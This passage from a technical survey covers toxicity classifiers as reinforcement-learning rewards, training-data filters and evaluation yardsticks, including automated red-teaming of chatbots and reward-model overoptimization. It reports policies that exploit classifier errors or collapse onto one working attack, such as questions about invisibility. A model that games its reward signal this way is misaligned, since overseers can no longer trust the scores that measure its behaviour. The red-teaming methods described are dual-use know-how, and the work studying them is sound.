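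Wu and colleagues trained a larger GPT-2 with each of the two rewards and a KL penalty, on texts of up to 48 tokens. The toxicity column gives the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. GeDi and DExperts steer the model's choice of words without retraining it.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
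| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.932 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

The sentence rewards cut toxicity by more than half and left the text about as fluent and varied as GPT-2's. Toxicity also fell faster during training, but this required more queries to Perspective.

Wu and colleagues did not measure degeneration separately. Their figures would show whether a text was gibberish or repetitive, but not whether the model gave the same bland answer to many different prompts. Perspective was also used for both the training reward and the evaluation, and no human rated the texts for toxicity, so the result of 0.081 mainly shows that training lowered Perspective's score.

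### Detoxification as a test task

Researchers still use such rewards, often to try out new training methods. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used 1 minus the Perspective score as the reward and, like Wu and colleagues, measured the result with Perspective. *RL-IF* (2026) trained the open 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo against a ready-made toxicity classifier and reported that its data selection method made training more than three times as fast. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used one hate speech classifier as the reward and an independent one to measure toxicity. This is a better test because exploiting an error that only the first classifier makes can't improve the measured result.

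Even with a correct classifier, training can leave rare failures in place. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the policy generates it, which becomes rarer as training succeeds. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* demonstrates this on a very small task. A small GPT-2 continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. There were so few possible outputs that the researchers could calculate the total probability of all continuations containing a word from a list of mostly swear words.

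Under ordinary training, the probability of a listed word dropped quickly and then almost stopped falling. The paper's method trains a second model to write low-scoring text, then lowers the policy's probability of writing that text. This reduced the probability of a listed word much further, but the average reward was nearly identical for all methods. Average reward is therefore a poor measure of how often a policy still writes something toxic. The paper's larger experiments use reward models trained on human preferences instead of a toxicity classifier.

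### Questions that draw offensive replies

Testing a system by trying to make it misbehave is called red teaming. In Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The policy, another copy of Gopher, wrote opening questions for the chatbot. A smaller classifier, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability p that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The reward was

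−ln(1 − p).

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.90. The policy therefore gains a lot from replies that the classifier scores close to 1.

Perez and colleagues trained policies with three strengths of the KL penalty. They compared them with questions from untrained Gopher, from a copy trained to imitate successful questions, and from paid human testers:

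| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gopher | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Imitation of successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 69.1% |

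With the strongest penalty, the policy drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human testers did, and its questions were somewhat less varied than theirs. With the weakest penalty, it drew them three times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A typical question was what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

This policy kept repeating one tactic that worked. Someone checking whether a chatbot is safe to release learns little more from a thousand questions about invisibility than from one. The less successful policies and the untrained model exposed a wider range of problems, including insults to the user and jokes about dyslexic people.

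### Why a diversity reward helps

Suppose one question draws an offensive reply 60% of the time and a very different one does so 50% of the time. A policy that only maximizes its success rate should always ask the first. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither the reward nor the KL penalty encourages the policy to look for new questions. Once the policy has found a few that work, training makes it ask them more often and try fewer others.

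They added a reward for novelty, which falls when a question resembles those the policy wrote earlier in training. They measured resemblance by shared word sequences and by the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. If repetition lowers the total reward for the first question in the example by 0.3, it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, below the 0.5 for the second. Training then pushes the policy toward the second question, and later away from that one too as it is repeated.

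In their tests on models trained to follow instructions, adding the novelty reward to reinforcement learning made the questions more varied and drew more toxic replies. They attribute this to wider exploration, which uncovers better questions. Simpler remedies were less effective. A heavier KL penalty increased variety but drew fewer toxic replies. Choosing words more randomly helped somewhat, but a policy can do this and still produce only variations on a few questions it has already found.

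In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to write prompts for GPT-2 to continue, and rewarded variety among the prompts in each training batch. A toxicity classifier, used in place of a human judge, labeled 31% of the continuations toxic, compared with less than 1% of GPT-2's unprompted text. The prompts were repetitive and often ungrammatical, but they covered several subjects.

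Without the diversity term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the continuations counted as toxic. This failure differs from the questions about invisibility because the policy had settled on prompts that didn't work. The paper doesn't report the reward during this run, so the policy may have either fooled the classifiers that supplied the reward or failed to learn.

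More recent work tries to prevent collapse by changing the training objective. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the policy to generate each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In the example with two questions, the policy would generate the first 55% of the time and the second 45%, instead of always generating the first.

Rewarding diversity can also backfire. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training and raised it on other kinds. But when the researchers added the term to their best training settings, training collapsed completely, and they couldn't explain why. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which generates toxic data for research, found that rewarding a model for its own toxic text led to overoptimization and a collapse in meaning unless training included an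 extra stabilizing step. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) still treats the loss of variety as something testers need to track alongside the success rate.

### A real weakness or a classifier error

A high success rate can mean that the policy has found a weakness in the chatbot or a mistake in the classifier. The questions about invisibility seem to have exposed a real weakness, though a fairly mild one. When asked to pick a superpower, the chatbot chose invisibility because it would be useful for spying on people. However, the 42.3% figure comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may consist of replies that people wouldn't find offensive.

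That classifier had at least one shortcut, based on a turn's position rather than its words. In its training conversations, the people trying to provoke the chatbot always spoke first, so offensive remarks were 3.5 times as common in the odd-numbered turns. Perez and colleagues noticed that the classifier flagged too many of the opening questions. When they moved each question to the second turn by adding "Hello" before it, the share of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5. The shortcut inflated the scores of the questions, not those of the replies, which determined the reward.

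Casper and colleagues saw a clearer case of classifier error when they rewarded false statements instead of toxic ones. They trained classifiers on an existing collection of true and false claims and used them to reward prompts for a version of GPT-3. The classifiers labeled 95% of the resulting text false, but much of it was violent or abusive rambling that made no claim at all. The classifiers had learned only the labels "true" and "false", so they could not reject such text. When the researchers instead trained classifiers on GPT-3's own statements and added a third label, "neither", the policy's prompts drew out political claims of the sort found in misinformation.

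Some of the evidence from Hong and colleagues has the same weakness. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2, a chatbot that Meta had trained to avoid them. The main text gives four examples. One reply politely tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen rated it 94% likely to be toxic. Another politely denies that college football is a real activity, and scored 51%. A third, which says that a Chinese cook has no personal life, is arguably demeaning. The replies are confused, but at least two of the four aren't toxic, so the 196 probably include many false alarms.

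A diversity reward can't correct such errors, because it rewards variety whether the prompts exploit the classifier's mistakes or the target model's weaknesses. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) found that a RoBERTa hate speech classifier gave high rewards to prompts that didn't draw toxic replies from Llama 2. Policies trained with and without a novelty reward both exploited the classifier. Using Llama Guard, a larger moderation model, as the reward classifier reduced the problem. Reading a sample of the replies or scoring them with a second classifier would reveal such errors. However, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that, like much of the field, it relies on automated graders for both the reward and part of the evaluation.

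Reinforcement learning can also teach a policy to write implied hostility that toxicity classifiers miss, an error that is harder to notice than a false positive. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) showed this with a reward designed to favour such text.

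## Toxicity classifiers as filters on data and as yardsticks for models

Before training a language model, developers often run a toxicity classifier over the training text and delete documents that score above a threshold. This optimizes against the classifier less strongly than reinforcement learning does. A policy can invent text that nobody would write, whereas a filter selects once from existing documents, so it can't produce gibberish or steer every text toward a wedding party. But because a filter applies the same rule to a whole corpus, one lexical shortcut can remove thousands of harmless documents.

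Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, and 2,000 of them contain an identity term. Among both the documents with an identity term and those without one, 5% are toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of the toxic ones. Because identity terms raise its scores, it also flags 20% of the harmless documents that contain one, compared with 2% of the harmless documents that don't.

| | With the term | Without the term |
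|---|---|---|
| All documents | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Toxic documents removed | 80 | 3,920 |
| Harmless documents removed | 380 | 1,862 |
| Share removed | 23% | 5.9% |
| Toxic documents left | 20 | 980 |

The filter cuts the toxic share of the corpus from 5% to 1.1%. But it removes documents with the term at almost four times the rate of documents without it, although the two groups were equally toxic before filtering. Of the removed documents with the term, 83% were harmless.

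### A list of bad words

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models such as T5, excludes every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words. The list, which includes "sex" and "porn", was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this filter to see what it had removed.

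The list deleted about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which contained 21% of the text. By these figures, the deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430. One likely reason is that a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word, and a single occurrence is enough to delete it.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among documents that mentioned the identity terms they checked, those mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be deleted. They read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant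 to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These rates are rough, because a model trained on tweets estimated each document's dialect from its words. In the finished C4, 0.07% of documents counted as African American English.

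*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the same C4 list and three other filters on sentences from the web. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7%, because it contains no words specific to transgender people.

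Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower.

### Filters in use

Word lists are only one way to filter training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data and found eight kinds of filter meant to reduce harm.

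*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, describes a filter that uses a separate small toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, trained on vectors from an existing multilingual model. The developers removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. Removing a fixed share avoids choosing a threshold for nine classifiers whose scores may not be comparable. But if fewer than 5% of a language's documents are toxic, the filter also removes the harmless documents that the classifier scores as most toxic.

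Dolma, an open training corpus, comes with a FastText filter trained on Jigsaw's comments. FastText is a very fast design that mostly ignores word order. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents Celadon, a classifier for old books and other public-domain text, and warns that it may not work on web pages without adaptation.

Large language models make far fewer of these mistakes, as their HateCheck results show, but running them on billions of documents takes a lot of computation. Celadon needs 5 minutes to score 100,000 samples, whereas Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters needs 3.4 hours. At those speeds, scoring as many documents as C4 contains would take Celadon about 13 days and Llama about 17 months. Developers can divide the work among many machines, but Llama would still need about 40 times as much machine time. The classifiers that process the most text are therefore often among the simplest.

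### What a filtered model loses

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the effect of filtering by training 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, most of them on different selections from C4 and the Pile, another public collection. For the toxicity experiments, they scored the documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. One filter instead removed the least toxic documents. The table shows results for C4 without its word-list filter, as changes relative to a model trained on all the data.

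| Documents removed | Data left | Recognizing toxicity | Toxic output | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |

Models trained on more heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it, even after further training on labelled examples. They were also slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Longpre and colleagues note that smaller training sets may explain some of this. Dataset size can't explain all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved the answers, as did removing low-quality text with a separate filter.

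Part of the explanation may be that toxic documents are often well written. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and also scored high for quality, so a filter that removes swearing and sex will remove many novels.

The evidence for the 52.1% drop is weaker than the evidence for the losses. Perspective scores determined which documents were deleted and were also used to evaluate the models' output, so the drop partly reflects a model learning to avoid whatever Perspective scores as toxic. The losses were measured on datasets with their own labels.

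Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, looked at which texts a filtered model predicts worse. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and others on only the C4 documents that scored below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

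The loss per token, −(1/n) ln p for a text of n tokens with probability p, measures how well a model predicts text. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, it rose more for sentences about women than for those about men, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. It also rose more for sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. The rise was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

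A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a filter is harmless. Welbl and colleagues show this for a filter on a model's output that accepts a flagged text only with a small probability ε and otherwise makes the model try again. The probability of any text under the filtered model is then at least ε times its original probability, so the loss per token can rise by at most

−(ln ε)/n.

With ε at one in 100 million and a text of 500 tokens, this is 0.037, which is under 2% of the original model's loss of 2.37. A filter that blocked nearly all text about actresses could therefore leave the loss almost unchanged. So a small gap between groups is only weak evidence of fairness, though a large gap is evidence of bias.

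### Dialects and identity terms

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One trains the model further on harmless comments only, which is a form of data filtering. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steer the model away from toxic text during generation. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. All four depend on the labels in Civil Comments.

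The researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets, using pairs with the same meaning in African American English and white-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 tweets that mentioned minorities and that Perspective rated harmless. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities. Some of the increase came from the switch from comments to tweets, but that switch affected every group.

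Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African American English and white-aligned English. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English. At the strongest setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high. This ratio probably exaggerates what a user would notice, since GeDi's default setting makes perplexity nearly infinite even though the model still produces sentences.

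In a more practical test, crowd workers compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's own. The detoxified models were less toxic, but most were also less fluent, and they did worse on every measure of quality when the prompt was in African American English. Their continuations were particularly likely to go off topic. Workers judged GeDi's continuation to be the more on-topic one only half as often for these prompts as for those in white-aligned English.

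Xu and colleagues blame the damage on the skewed toxicity labels described earlier, which all four methods use. They didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels, so they haven't measured how much of the damage better labels would prevent.

### What the classifier still flags

Filtering also changes how much a high toxicity score can be trusted. The classifier from the invented corpus catches 80% of toxic texts. If it also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and 5% of a model's output is toxic, 68% of its flags are correct. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, only 17% are correct, because there is less toxic text to find and the classifier still flags 2% of the harmless text.

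Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model, deliberately including many with high Perspective scores. Average human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's, so the filters helped. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives. One was an advertisement for a music program called "Idiot B+", which scored 0.81. A continuation about a parent proud of "a beautiful gay son" scored lower, at 0.52.

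The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the continuations that Perspective flagged in the unfiltered model's output, and in 30.2% after the strictest filtering of the training data. The share could rise this much even if the model wrote "gay" no more often. If Perspective flagged 1,000 continuations, 41 of them containing the word, and filtering eliminated 864 of the others but none of the 41, the word's share would rise to 30%. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged a third of them toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

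Perspective's scores and human ratings also disagree about dialect. By Perspective's scores, the strictly filtered model produced a toxic continuation for 22% of tweet prompts in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. With 100 samples per dialect and model, the human ratings can't rule out a small difference, but they don't support the one in Perspective's scores.

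Perspective's scores also followed human judgement less closely after filtering. The rank correlation between the two fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one, and to 0.17 when a second classifier also filtered the output. Part of this decline is expected, because there is little left to rank when nearly all the texts are harmless. With PPLM alone, however, the correlation was higher, at 0.59.

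### The case for keeping some toxic text

If filtering makes models worse at recognizing abuse, some toxic text may be useful in training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OLMo-1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters. The researchers kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied how much text they added from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the data.

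In their argument, a network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal vectors, and some directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. If the directions for toxicity and illness have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving a vector one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from illness. In a very small transformer trained on artificial sequences, a pattern's direction overlapped less with the others when the pattern was more common in the data. Training on a larger amount of toxic text might therefore give toxicity a more separate direction, which developers could suppress with less damage to other concepts.

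To suppress toxicity, Li and colleagues identified the 30 attention heads whose activity best indicated it and shifted their output away from it as the model wrote. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful and training it with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of ToxiGen prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text.

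| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was, as expected, more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but with every treatment it was less toxic. Weak steering gives the clearest comparison because the two models' losses are almost equal. Strong steering gave the 4chan model a score of 2.6 but harmed its general performance more than the C4 model's. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered model more toxic again.

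The steered 4chan model also resisted attack somewhat better than the steered C4 model. A gradient search for prompts that draw harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the steered C4 model. The search succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models when they were not steered.

These models are small, and the experiment again used Perspective to score toxicity. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements in the 2024 audit, so a low score may partly mean that the hostility became subtler. The experiment also added a forum full of abuse rather than restoring the web pages that a filter had removed. The results support keeping some genuinely toxic text, but they don't measure the value of the harmless pages that filters delete by mistake.

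### One tool as filter and yardstick

Researchers have used Perspective in both roles more than any other classifier. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data, and in 61 to evaluate language models. Welbl and colleagues explain in a footnote that they filtered with Perspective rather than their own BERT classifier because Perspective most closely matched the score they would later use for evaluation.

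If the developers check the filtered version of the invented corpus with the same classifier that filtered it, they will find no toxic documents, because the classifier has already removed everything it would flag. The score therefore reflects neither the 1,000 toxic documents that remain nor the 2,242 harmless ones that are missing.

The same false positives distort the results when a classifier is used to score a model's output. Suppose two models each write 10,000 harmless texts, and the first uses an identity term in 200 of them while the second never does. If the classifier wrongly flags 20% of texts with the term and 2% of texts without it, it flags 236 texts from the first model and 200 from the second. The second model looks 15% less toxic only because it never mentions the group. If it learned to do this from filtered training data, the evaluation treats a harm caused by filtering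 as an improvement.

Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in the research literature. Researchers used Perspective to label datasets, trained classifiers and detoxification methods on those labels, and then evaluated the results with Perspective's scores. A model that reproduces Perspective's shortcuts does well on such a test because the scores depend on the same shortcuts.

Jigsaw also updates Perspective without announcement, so studies run at different times may measure toxicity differently. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined the effect on published results. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking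 of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. Someone comparing an old published score with a new one could therefore mistake an update to Perspective for a safer model.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, an undocumented limit. Developers who submitted whole web pages for filtering would have judged each page by its opening lines.

Updating a classifier can correct later scores, but it can't restore documents that an earlier version filtered out of a corpus. Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to rerun evaluations that relied on it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, or calibrated open classifiers whose exact version researchers can record. Detoxify meets only part of that need, because it was trained on Jigsaw's labels and may share Perspective's errors.

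## Whether larger models and preference-trained reward models keep the shortcuts

Many of the failures described so far come from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, trained on one kind of label. Reward models are larger and learn something broader, namely which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, the reward r. In the standard training method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

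p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The difference between two answers' rewards is therefore the log odds that people prefer one to the other, so a word can become a shortcut much as it does in a toxicity classifier. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons only one of the two answers names a particular social group, and people chose the other answer 800 times. If nothing else in the answers helps predict the choice, the best-fitting reward for the name is ln(200/800), or about −1.4. Every answer that names the group then loses 1.4 in reward, whether it insults the group or states a fact about it.

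### Every token as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, compared with about 66 million in DistilBERT. All ten came from the leaderboard of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, and nine were in the top twenty. Independent developers had built them on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, because no major lab had yet released its own reward model.

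The researchers used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama models. This ranks every possible one-token answer, whereas a HotFlip-style search can miss the best one.

The top answers were mostly sensible. The smallest Gemma model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. A Llama model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mainly to slurs, "Hitler" and words for rape and murder, but its two dozen lowest also included "blacks" and, for no obvious reason, "pathologist". The Llama model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of program code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in its vocabulary,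 below "jihadists".

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 topics. The researchers asked the models for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and ranked the same topics by the reward each received.

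| Topic | Rank among people | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for groups and for sex are a side effect of training reward models to be harmless. If the names of groups appear mostly in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, a reward model learns to score those names low, as in the invented example above. They compare this to the identity-term bias of hate speech classifiers. They couldn't check the explanation because developers had documented the training data poorly.

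The gradient search they ran on the smallest Gemma model supports a version of this explanation. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers to the question about the greatest thing, and also to a question about the worst thing, where a low score is correct. Together, these results suggest a general penalty for naming Jewish people in a short answer more than a negative association with them. Training a chatbot against such a reward could still teach it to avoid mentioning the group.

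The comparison with people is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Visitors to EloEverything are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and some topics appeared in only six comparisons. The visitors were also ranking topics for fun, not judging what a chatbot should say. Someone who ranks "Black people" above "Electronics" might still object to a chatbot that names any race as the greatest thing ever. The models also disagreed with people about harmless topics such as electronics, so harmlessness training can't explain every gap.

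One-word answers also give the reward model no context beyond the question, so the test shows how it scores a word alone, not whether it would still penalize the word in a thoughtful paragraph. A large model could have strong associations with single words but override them whenever a sentence supplies better evidence.

Rewards also rose with how common a word is in English. The link was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for "the best thing ever", in eight for "the greatest" and in seven for "the worst". Positive words tend to be more common, which could explain the link for the first two questions. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for each word's sentiment, the link was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. The evidence that frequency itself matters is therefore good for the "worst" question but rather weak for the "best" question.

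The gradient search also found high-scoring answers that nobody would write. Its best short answers to the original question put "LIFE" or "LOVE" next to asterisks, which chatbots use to mark bold type. They scored more than 9, while "LOVE" alone scored 4.6. Taken at face value, a difference of 4.4 means 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. When the researchers allowed longer answers, the search produced a string that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. The string is ungrammatical, but unlike the triggers for sentiment classifiers, it is recognizably related to the question.

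### Word preferences from before the preference data

A word's reward can have sources other than skewed comparisons. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), examines why Gemma reward models favoured "love" and Llama reward models "freedom", even when one developer had trained both on the same comparisons. It uses a list of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual goals, such as "success") and *communion* (relationships, such as "family"). Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma reward models did.

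The same difference exists in the original language models, before anybody trains them on preferences. To measure it, the researchers reversed the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If a reward r turns a language model ρ into π, then r equals β log(π/ρ) plus a constant, so the difference between any two language models can be treated as a reward. Very rare tokens distort this measure, so they weighted it by how often the models would produce the token:

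score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama. For a word with a probability of 1% under Gemma and 30% under Llama, the score is 0.155 × 3.4, or 0.53. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger logarithm, 6.9, but a score of practically zero. "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens for one pair of small models, and "Love" had the second lowest.

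"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap usually grew with model size, so size alone doesn't remove this kind of word preference. The largest Llama model had 70 billion parameters, and the largest Gemma model had 27 billion.

More preference data reduces the differences between reward models built on different base models. Christian and colleagues trained a small Gemma and a small Llama on identical comparisons and repeated the one-word test during training. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000.

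The preference between "love" and "freedom" shows that part of a word's reward can predate the human judgements the model is supposed to predict. Correcting the labels, which reduced dialect bias in toxicity classifiers, would not remove that part. The preference is not an error in the way a low score for "homosexuals" is, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer.

### How far optimization can go before quality falls

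A sensible ranking of single words doesn't show how well a reward model works when answers are optimized against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Human judgements of every optimized policy would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller *proxy* models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model.

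The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, which gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization offsets that improvement.

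For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2 (a divergence of 4 nats), which takes about 150 answers per prompt. At twice that distance, the gain is gone. With a better proxy, whose β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 answers.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so developers could optimize against them for longer and reach a higher peak gold score. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the larger proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence.

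Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, the gold score keeps rising, by about half as much as the proxy's. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from cues that stop working outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy eventually writes answers that are far too long. The lexical shortcuts in sentiment classifiers fail under optimization in the same way.

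The experiment can't detect a shortcut that the gold model shares. If the gold model also gave higher scores to answers with asterisks, the asterisks would count as a real improvement. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels and had the same GPT-3 architecture, so they probably share some of its shortcuts. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from a larger reward model, and people might see quality fall sooner than the curves show.

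*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to newer methods that train a policy on human choices without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

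*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

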